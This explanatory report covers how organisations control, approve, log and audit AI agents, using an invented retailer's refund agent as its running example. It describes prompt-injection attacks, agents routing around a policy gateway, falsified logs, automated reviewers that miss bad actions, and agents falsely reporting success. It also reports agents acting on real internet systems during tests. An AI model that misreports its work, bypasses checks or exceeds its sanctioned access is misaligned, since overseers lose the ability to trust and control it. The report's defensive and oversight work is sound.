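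Both of the 2026 models in *aiAuthZ* resisted every attack without any defence, so on that test the gateway only reduced usefulness, by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Dropping the gateway on that basis would be rash, because zero successful attacks in 20 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The gateway also blocked seven calls aimed at the attacker's goals, so the models had not ignored the planted text entirely. With a technique that marks untrusted text in the prompt, successful attacks on one model rose from zero to two, though with so few cases that may be chance.

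An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on how users phrase their requests. On the bank tasks, *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request. A specific instruction such as "Pay this invoice for €120" is therefore safer than an open one such as "deal with my post".

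### Harm within the agent's permissions

The attacks that still succeed mostly use permissions the agent is supposed to have. In *NOMOS*, the rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account in the 240 bank cases where an agent attempted one. But in 2.8% of the bank cases with one model and 7.9% with another, the agent sent the money to somebody the user had paid before, which the rules allowed because paying a known payee is normal.

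*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* had a similar result. With an outside check in place, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against one small model and 12 of 156 against a larger one from the same family. All the successful attacks were in a single task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to falsify content. The policy allowed every call in that task, so the check could not stop these attacks, and their success rate depended on the model.

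Several permitted actions can also add up to a harmful one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as typical of attacks on agents, but it can happen without an attacker. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a UK government security test, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without having to escape their sandbox.

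An organisation can shrink this category by turning more of its judgement into rules. Alhindi's team has an agent compare invoices with orders and delivery receipts. Ordinary software could make the same comparison and refuse any payment without a matching order and receipt, so a false invoice would need a false order too. *ConfGuard* applies the idea to industrial maintenance by rejecting values that are physically inconsistent with a model of the machine. Stricter rules also block some honest work, such as the first payment to a new payee in *aiAuthZ*.

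Some facts aren't in any database, so the retailer's software can't check them. It can confirm that a customer bought a kettle for €38, that it arrived four days ago and that the refund is going to her card, but not that the kettle was cracked. The retailer can accept this for small refunds and rely on its caps, but for larger ones a person has to look at the photograph.

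## When should a person approve an action, and does approval work?

An approval checkpoint makes an agent stop until a person accepts or rejects its proposed action. But in the largest test so far, people approved most of the dangerous requests they saw. An organisation should therefore use checkpoints sparingly and measure whether its reviewers notice dangerous requests.

### Which actions should wait for a person

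IMDA suggests four triggers for approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- atypical actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
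- actions the user has chosen, such as purchases above an amount she sets

The online retailer's tiers already relax the second trigger for small refunds. The third can catch things nobody thought to write a rule about, but software outside the model has to spot the anomaly, since a hijacked agent is unlikely to report itself. CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, can ask for approval again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier, for example because it also writes a file to an unexpected place.

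Letting users choose which actions need their approval may protect them less than it seems to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions the agent asked them about. People who had to decide on every action approved only 40% of the overreaching ones. Some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Still, a user who knows she will never want an action should write "never", because that rule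 doesn't depend on her attention later.

The four triggers do not include unclear instructions, although IMDA separately suggests prompting agents to ask for clarification. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents and found that 57% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

### What a usable request contains

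Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That line can reveal very little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. CodeBuddy, for instance, explains a long backup command in plain language and says the original database will not change. Such an explanation helps only if it is true, and an agent under an attacker's influence could write a reassuring but false one.

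*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the facts from a separate record of what the agent did. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To see the problem, the reviewer needs the user's original restriction, the exact action, the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and a way to check the evidence.

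Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, add that a request should show whether the action can be undone, and should separate refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. For an invented €180 refund, the retailer's request might look like this:

```
Action        Pay €180 to the card that paid for the order
Why it waits  Refunds from €50 to €200 need approval
Claim         Blender arrived broken; photograph attached
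Records       Order cost €180, delivered 6 days ago, no earlier refund
Effect        Full refund; the shop cannot recall the payment
Not checked   Whether the photograph shows this blender

[Accept]  [Reject this payment]  [Reject and pass the case to staff]
```

After the middle choice the agent may propose something else, such as a replacement. The last one takes the case away from it.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions between them:

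| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The adjusted estimate is that rearranging the information reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no reduction. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than reviewers would see at work, so in practice they may do worse than even the 24% suggests.

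### Editing a plan, and working while a request waits

Accepting or rejecting is enough for a simple action such as opening a database. When an agent submits a plan for a longer task, IMDA suggests that editing the plan may be more productive. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes to refund all 60 buyers of a faulty batch of kettles. An employee who knows that 12 of them already have replacements can remove those 12 and approve the rest. If she only rejected the plan, the agent would have to guess what was wrong with it.

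People do seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans its programming agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most single commands are harmless, so the difference doesn't directly measure attention. But the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%, compared with 34% for risky commands), and a misunderstanding is often visible in the plan.

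An agent's plan can change with every result, so approval should cover only the actions, amounts and recipients listed in the approved plan. Anything else needs a new request.

While the employee decides, the software can store the exact payment the agent proposed and let the agent start on the next complaint. Only steps that depend on the answer have to wait, such as the email telling the customer that her money is on its way. When the employee accepts, the software should run its policy check again, because a colleague may have since refunded the same order. It should then execute the stored payment rather than ask the model to write a new one. If no reviewer is reachable, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. For a refund, that should mean passing the case to staff, so that the customer doesn't get a refusal nobody decided on.

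### What approval costs

Approving the retailer's 150 middle-sized refunds at two minutes each takes 5 hours of staff time a day. If employees also had to approve the 800 small ones, the total would be about 32 hours, the full working day of four people.

Reviewers could easily shrink that figure by deciding faster. The people in Yan's study who decided on every action spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, one employee could click through 950 refunds in just over two hours, and every refund would be recorded as approved by a person.

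Staff hours also understate the burden of supervising agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### How often reviewers catch a bad action

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study in 2026. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

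The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the result to argue for replacing manual approval in a product it sells. But 13.6% is so low that even a large correction would leave most dangerous commands approved.

People did better in the two smaller studies. Those asked to approve each action in Yan's simulation blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the display. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but in both smaller studies, bad requests were common and each person made fewer than 20 decisions. Most approval work instead involves long runs of harmless requests with a rare bad one.

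The decline within Anthropic's sessions could come from fatigue or from automation bias, since testers had seen dozens of harmless requests by then. The study can't separate the two. Either way, an employee who handles all 150 of the retailer's requests would pass the fiftieth before lunch. Dividing the requests among several people seems sensible, although nobody has tested this for refunds.

### Habits and experience

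Many developers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and this held after the researchers adjusted for how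 much they used agents. This is only a correlation, but it gives little support to the idea that awareness training will fix the problem.

Experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News, reporting on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, writes that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic cautions that part of the shift may be people changing a default setting they never liked. Watching and interrupting can work well for code but would do little to prevent wrong refunds, because the money has gone by the time anyone reacts.

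### When the reviewer takes the blame

Suppose a fraudster claims €180 from the retailer with a photograph copied from the web, and an employee approves the payment as her 140th request of the day. She couldn't have recognised the picture, and her manager judges her on speed, but she is the approver on record. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. On this view, a checkpoint can be worse than none, because it protects no one from the failure and lets the organisation avoid blame.

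One response is to use fewer checkpoints and make each one more effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the software sent the reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test makes that assumption plausible.

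IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. A very low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent rarely errs. Response times are ambiguous too. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers approved unsafe actions most often with the display that they responded to fastest, but they were also faster with the display arranged around consequences than with the full log, and no less accurate. A four-second approval is suspicious mainly when the request contains a photograph that the reviewer had to open.

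Planted test cases measure reviewers' attention directly. Anthropic ran them safely in its study by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the command did nothing. The retailer could add two false claims a day to the queue, with payment disabled. If reviewers caught 30 of the 40 claims planted over 20 working days, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 60% and 86%. That is precise enough to tell a working checkpoint from one that rarely catches fraud. Staff should know that tests happen, and the claims need to resemble real fraud, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests instead.

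These measures make approval more effective, but the organisation still has to decide who takes the blame. It seems fair to hold a reviewer responsible for what she could have seen in the request in the time she had, provided she had real authority to refuse. Whoever set up the checkpoint is responsible for whether it works at all. PwC Singapore divides the work for its report-drafting system in roughly this way.

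### Replacing some approvals with an automated reviewer

Several programming agents now send requests to a second language model, which approves or blocks them. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. OpenAI's version for Codex reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how few actions then reach the user. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and the other 720 go to the reviewer. It blocks seven, and in four cases the agent finds a safer route, so only three reach the user.

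Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. When the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive.

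The developers' error rates look good. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code independently and got much worse results:

| Source | Test | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went too far; 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
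| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of an agent going too far; real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Three products, original requests | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same actions, with limits written out | 8–26% | 2–3% |

Much of the gap comes from the reviewing model's limited information. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. A person who knew the team might have caught some of these. Stronger models mostly didn't help, and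 one improved its score only by refusing to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

Adding a sentence such as "delete only files that belong to Alex" helped far more. When the agents repeated the 128 operations tasks with the limits written out, none proposed an action outside them. This is a best case, because the researchers derived the sentences from the answer key. Even so, writing out the limits takes little effort and works before any reviewer is involved.

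Anthropic found a related weakness in its own misses, where the model usually identified the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead their reviewer into approving commands, and warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

An automated reviewer is therefore probably better than a person who clicks without reading, but worse than one who reads carefully and knows the context. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The retailer could start with its 800 small refunds, which no person checks now, so every false claim the model catches is a gain. Before replacing the employees who approve the middle group, it should send the same planted claims to the model and those employees and compare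 the results.

### Who is accountable for an automated approval

A reviewing model can't be accountable, and its developer is unlikely to accept liability for each decision unless a contract requires it. The organisation that uses the agent therefore keeps its duties to customers. Within the organisation, responsibility falls on whoever chose to replace a human reviewer with a model and so accepted its error rate.

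A company may start sending approval requests to a model instead of employees without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen overnight when a product changes its default, although administrators of Claude Code can lock the setting or turn the feature off. For high-risk systems, Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard on Article 14 must address the gap in human oversight that multi-step autonomy creates. A second model can't simply replace the people whom that article requires.

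At the retailer, the manager who accepted the risk of unapproved refunds should make this decision too. Her record should state which approvals the model now gives, how many planted claims it missed, and at what miss rate she would return the work to staff.

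## How can an agent's actions be recorded and audited?

The online retailer's agent pays about 800 small refunds a day that no employee reviews. To find out whether those payments were right, the retailer needs an action log, a record of what the agent did, under whose authority, with what inputs and with what result. The log is good evidence only if software outside the agent's control writes it and someone regularly checks it against other records, such as the bank's.

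### What to record

This invented entry covers the €180 refund for a broken blender, which an employee had to approve:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| **Time and case** | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07; complaint 5127 | Log server |
| **Agent and version** | Refund agent 3.2, with the model, tools and memory listed in configuration 61 | Identity system |
| **Acting for** | Customer service department | Identity system |
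| **Instruction** | "Settle complaint 5127", under standing instructions version 14 | Agent's software |
| **Tool and inputs** | Refund: order 80417, €180, card that paid for the order | Policy check |
| **Permission relied on** | Token 7f3a, for refunds on order 80417 only, expiring at 10:50 | Authorisation server |
| **Policy decision** | Policy version 7: held at 10:40:50 because the total is €50 or more; passed a second check after approval | Policy check |
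| **Approver** | Employee 27 accepted this order, amount and card at 10:42:05 | Approval system |
| **Result** | Paid, bank reference P-88213 | Payment system |
| **State before and after** | Refunded on this order: €0 before, €180 after | Order database |
| **Hash of previous entry** | c41e… | Log server |

If the customer says her money never arrived, an employee can trace the payment by its bank reference. If the payment was wrong, the version numbers show which rule and which model to examine. The log should also include calls that the policy check blocked, because a series of blocked calls may be the first sign of an attack.

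Draft standards require less. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written for the internet standards body IETF, lists seven things that every audit record must contain, including the agent's identifier, whoever it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the decision. An IETF working group has since replaced that draft, but Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the replacement's minimum fields still omit an action's inputs. A log could therefore comply by recording that the agent requested a refund and got permission, without recording the amount or the card.

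### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent usually ends a task with a summary of what it did, but the summary can be false, so it is not a reliable record. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied simulated customer-service conversations and found that agents sometimes told customers about refunds that did not exist in the database. On the retail tasks, agents failed in 895 of 4,029 conversations and claimed success in 47% of those failures, or roughly one in ten of all retail conversations.

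Agents also misreport their work on real programming tasks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In an example from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported "All tests pass" when its log showed that it had only searched the test files. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores its models for "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it has seen in programming work.

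A second language model can't reliably detect false claims of success by reading the conversation. Advani tested five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. They tended to rate a task as successful if the agent's closing message was confident. On telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome, false claims made up only 3% of failures. The retailer can add a similar check by holding the agent's "your refund is on its way" message until the payment system confirms the payment.

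The agent's account is still useful for finding out why something went wrong. According to IMDA, an agent tested by Google and the Singapore agencies put unnecessary personal details into applications for social assistance. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it was given. The retailer can keep such reasoning in the log, labelled as the agent's own account.

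### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If the agent can write to its own log, an attacker who controls the agent can delete the evidence. The agent's account should therefore not be able to change or delete entries, and the log should sit on a separate server. Even then, the log depends on the ordinary software around the model, which decides what to send to the server.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Records can have gaps even without an attack. When the model behind SWE-agent, a programming agent, asked for several tool calls at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each record looked complete. Careful reading doesn't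 help much either, since human readers noticed only 37% of the records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record, kept by a separate process that logs the messages to and from the model, the programs that start and the files that change. Checking each record against the other exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests covered only programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method may work less well on long business tasks.

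A record of messages alone can also contain false information. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the message log. The message log contained the false result, but the log of programs showed that the test had failed. For refunds, the equivalent is to check the bank's record as well as the message that the payment tool returned.

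Zhao proves that an agent's log alone can never establish that every action complied with a policy. For any history in which the agent complied, there is another possible history with one added forbidden action that the agent's software leaves out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, so checking only the log cannot distinguish them.

### How chained hashes reveal tampering

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

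```
hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n−1)
```

If someone changes €180 to €18 in the blender entry, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. An intruder with full control of the log server could recompute every later hash to make the chain look intact. To detect this, the retailer can send the latest hash every hour to someone the intruder can't reach, such as its auditor. If the intruder then rewrote older entries, the recomputed hashes wouldn't match the auditor's copy, but entries added since the last hash was sent could still be changed without detection.

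The gateway in *aiAuthZ* chains every decision it makes, and the paper acknowledges that this chain needs such an outside anchor. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes storing the hashes on a blockchain, but notes that Article 12 of the AI Act does not require cryptographic tamper evidence. A blockchain may be worthwhile where several companies distrust one another, but for one retailer an hourly message to its auditor is much simpler.

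A hash chain shows only that entries have not changed since the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues made an agent's software falsify its record in 28 runs, by omitting a reply or inventing a sentence, and the record's hash chain passed verification every time.

### Did the agent stay within its limits?

Auditors can ask whether an agent stayed within its limits, whether the limits would have stopped it if it had tried to exceed them, and whether they are still the right limits. The answers can differ, since an agent that never tried to send money to a stranger's card has stayed within its limits even if the check that should block such payments is broken.

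Software can do most of the checking for breaches, and can cover every refund. It compares each log entry with the policy version in force at the time, then matches the log against the bank's list of payments. If a log entry has no matching payment, a customer may have been wrongly assured of a refund. A payment missing from the log may mean that the agent can bypass the log, or that an employee used the agent's account.

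The auditor and the retailer should agree beforehand on what the audit will check. The claim "A person approves every large refund" is too vague. Zhao asks for the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. A more precise claim might be: "In November 2026, an employee approved the order, amount and card of every agent refund from €50 to €200 before payment, under policy version 7." The approval system and the bank would supply the records.

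One verified exception disproves this claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records cover every refund. If the approval system lost a day's data, the auditor should report that the claim can't be decided for that day and that the loss is a record-keeping fault. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the authorisation server's complete log contains no approval. The firm's policy requires approval on that server, so the claim is false, whatever the user meant by the click.

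### Do the limits work?

To test a limit, someone has to attempt the barred action and see what stops it. The retailer can do this in a copy of its system with payments disabled:

| Attempt | Required outcome |
|---|---|
| Refund €38 to a card that did not pay for the order | Refused |
| Refund €49 on a €100 order that already has a €10 refund | Held for approval |
| Refund minus €5,000 | Refused |
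| Send two €40 refunds at the same moment with €50 left under the daily cap | One paid, one held |
| Use yesterday's token | Payment system rejects it |
| Delete a log entry from the agent's account | Log server rejects it |

The tester should send test calls directly to the policy check. If she asks the agent to make them, the model may decline, leaving the check untested. Each attempt should also appear in the log.

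A separate test should run the agent and look for ways around the check. When *aiAuthZ* tested two agent products that still had their built-in tools for files, web access and commands, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Testers can also exploit an agent's helpfulness. IMDA reports that in the City Developments test, Knovel gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them or fill in the gaps.

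The retailer should repeat both tests after any change to the agent's tools, permissions or policy, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

### Are the limits still right?

The €50 threshold is sensible only if few of the payments below it are wrong. Software can't tell whether a kettle was cracked, so people have to check a sample of cases.

Suppose an employee checks 300 automatic refunds, chosen at random from the bank's list, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. For any random sample of *n* cases with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, here 3/300.

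An error rate of 1% would still mean 8 wrong refunds a day among 800, or 240 in a 30-day month. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't show that. To bring the limit down to one a day, or 0.125%, the retailer would need about 2,400 cases with no errors (3/0.00125), which would take 80 hours to review at two minutes each. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 13 a day.

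The calculation holds only if the employee recognises every wrong refund. If she catches only three in four of the wrong claims planted to test her, the limit for a clean sample rises from 1% to about 1.3%, or 11 wrong refunds a day.

Even so, the retailer can use the result to make a decision. At an average of €15 each, 8 wrong refunds a day cost €120. Checking all 800 by hand would take almost 27 hours and, at an illustrative €25 an hour, cost about €670, so on cost alone the retailer should keep the threshold. It should also sample the complaints the agent rejected, because a list of payments omits customers who were wrongly refused a refund.

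The manager also needs to know how often the agent reaches its cap and how quickly staff correct mistakes. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests measuring how long it takes to detect, contain and reverse wrong actions. A limit that was acceptable when staff reversed mistakes within an hour may be too loose if they now take a week.

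### What random samples miss

A random sample measures common errors well but is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose an agent handles 24,000 refunds in a month, and in one of them a planted instruction makes it reveal hundreds of customers' addresses. A sample of 300 refunds has a 1.25% chance of including that case. The sample would probably show no errors, and the calculation above would be correct but would not rule out a rare, serious error like this one.

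Targeted review looks where serious harm is more likely. At the retailer, this could include:

- refunds between €45 and €50
- refunds soon after a change of address
- customers or cards with several claims
- cases in which the policy check refused a call
- mismatches between the log and the bank's records

IMDA also suggests automatic alerts for attempts at unauthorised access and for unusually many repeated tool calls. A serious alert might pause the agent until someone has reviewed it, while a minor one can wait for a scheduled review. A simple classifier can also help choose cases for review. In Advani's work, one based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judging model when both flagged the same number of cases.

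Targeted review can't replace the random sample. If a reviewer picks 100 refunds because they look suspicious and finds that 10 are wrong, the reviewer can infer little about the error rate among the rest.

### Detecting drift

Behavioural drift is hard to see in single cases because each refund may look reasonable. In the retailer's example, small refunds averaged €15 with a standard deviation of €12. Over a week of 5,600 refunds, the average would typically vary by chance by only about €0.16 (12/√5,600). A rise in the weekly average to €16 would be about six times that variation. That increase would cost €800 a day without coming near the €15,000 cap.

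The rise might have an innocent cause, such as higher prices. To check whether the agent's behaviour has changed, the retailer can keep a few hundred old complaints and run them through the agent every week, with payments disabled. The complaints stay the same, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the agent or the systems it consults. The agent may answer the same complaint differently each time, so each complaint needs several runs.

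Versioned records then help find the cause. If the retailer has kept the model version, instructions, tool list, memory and policy from each month, it can run the same complaints with September's memory and then with March's, keeping everything else the same. If only changing the memory changes the results, the agent has probably learned something it shouldn't have. Nannini and colleagues consider this kind of tracing necessary for high-risk agents. It also works for the recruitment agent, whose provider could track how often graduates of each university reach the shortlist.

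The baseline should be the agent's behaviour when the organisation last approved it. Comparing each month only with the previous one could miss a slow drift, because each change would be small. The retailer might investigate if the weekly average moves by more than €0.50, and if it moves by more than €2, hand all refunds back to staff until someone has reassessed the agent. IMDA's triggers for a review also include changes outside the agent, such as a new line of business or a new law. A company that uses a model over the internet should stay on a fixed version if it can, and otherwise require the supplier to announce updates.

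### Privacy and retention

A detailed log is itself a risk because it may contain customers' complaints, photographs and addresses, and show how fast each employee works. Data protection law applies to all of this. The retailer can store the photograph in the complaints system and put only a reference to it in the log. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging an identifier or hash of an access token instead of the full token.

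Another draft submitted to the IETF replaces all personal data in the log with hashes. Someone could still identify a hashed phone number by hashing a suspected number and comparing the results, and software can try every possible number. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Deleting data seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may change, and IMDA wants records of failures to be impossible to delete. In *aiAuthZ*, the gateway encrypts the personal content and can later erase it while leaving the row in place, so the chain remains intact. Apart from the six-month minimum for high-risk systems, the AI Act sets no retention period for the deployer's logs. The retailer could erase a complaint's text once the customer can no longer dispute the refund, and keep the payment record for as long as tax law requires.

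### Auditing a vendor's agent

A company that buys an agent may not control the agent's log or know which model the agent uses. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record is written outside the agent's own software.

Vendors' test scores need similar scrutiny. Zhao ran his own benchmark of tools that detect excessive permissions. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent. The same rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the data source. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results on tasks like its own, alongside the score of a trivial method such as flagging everything.

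The retailer can still run some checks if the vendor won't cooperate. It has its bank records, and it can route the agent's payments through its own policy check, which keeps a log the vendor doesn't control. It can also attempt the barred actions itself to see whether they are blocked. If the vendor's product doesn't allow even this, the retailer should not give it access to payments.

### Independent audits and certification

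An outside auditor can check an agent against the company's own policy before there is an agreed standard for agents. The auditor and the company agree in advance on the claim to be tested and how the result will be judged. A lax policy is easy to satisfy, so the audit report should include the limits the policy sets. Accounting firms, security testers and certification bodies could all do parts of this work, as could an internal audit department that does not report to the agent's owner. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* calls for an independent audit at least once every 12 months, and others after significant changes.

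AIUC-1, a certification specifically for agents, is already on sale from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. Schellman, its first accredited auditor, says that certification involves testing the agent against thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and that the agent's behaviour is retested every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests of tool calls among the requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company runs the technical tests, while firms such as Schellman and BSI audit the customer's policies and controls.

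The scheme spread during 2026. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that two accounting-software companies obtained certificates, Fieldguide in May and BlackLine in November. It also reports that the American accountants' body AICPA announced a joint assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in October. Since June, certified companies have been able to display the certificate in their Cloud Security Alliance (2026) registry entries.

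Regular hostile testing makes AIUC-1 more relevant to agents than a management-system certificate alone. But the company that wrote the standard also runs the tests, and most public descriptions come from firms that sell the certification or related services. According to the version reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, the standard's logging control is mandatory and has a yearly frequency, but typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or settings. This shows that logging was switched on, but not that the log contains every refund an agent issued.

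Sensiba, another audit firm, says that the standard changes every quarter, so a buyer should ask which version a certificate refers to. The buyer should also ask which tools the tested agent had, because the agent may have had different permissions when it resisted thousands of attacks. The retailer could reasonably use the certificate to choose between vendors, then run its own tests on the €50 limit before the agent pays anyone.

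## What have real failures shown, and how should an organisation respond?

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents acted on real websites and real companies' systems during tests. In the best-documented cases, nothing in the software enforced the limit the agent was supposed to stay within, and sometimes months passed before anyone noticed. The online retailer's refund agent is far less powerful, but it can fail in similar ways, so the retailer needs a plan for stopping it, repairing the damage and telling people.

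### Simulations with a real internet connection

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

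In a "capture the flag" exercise, the models had to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models treated three real organisations as part of the exercise, and two of them knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data.

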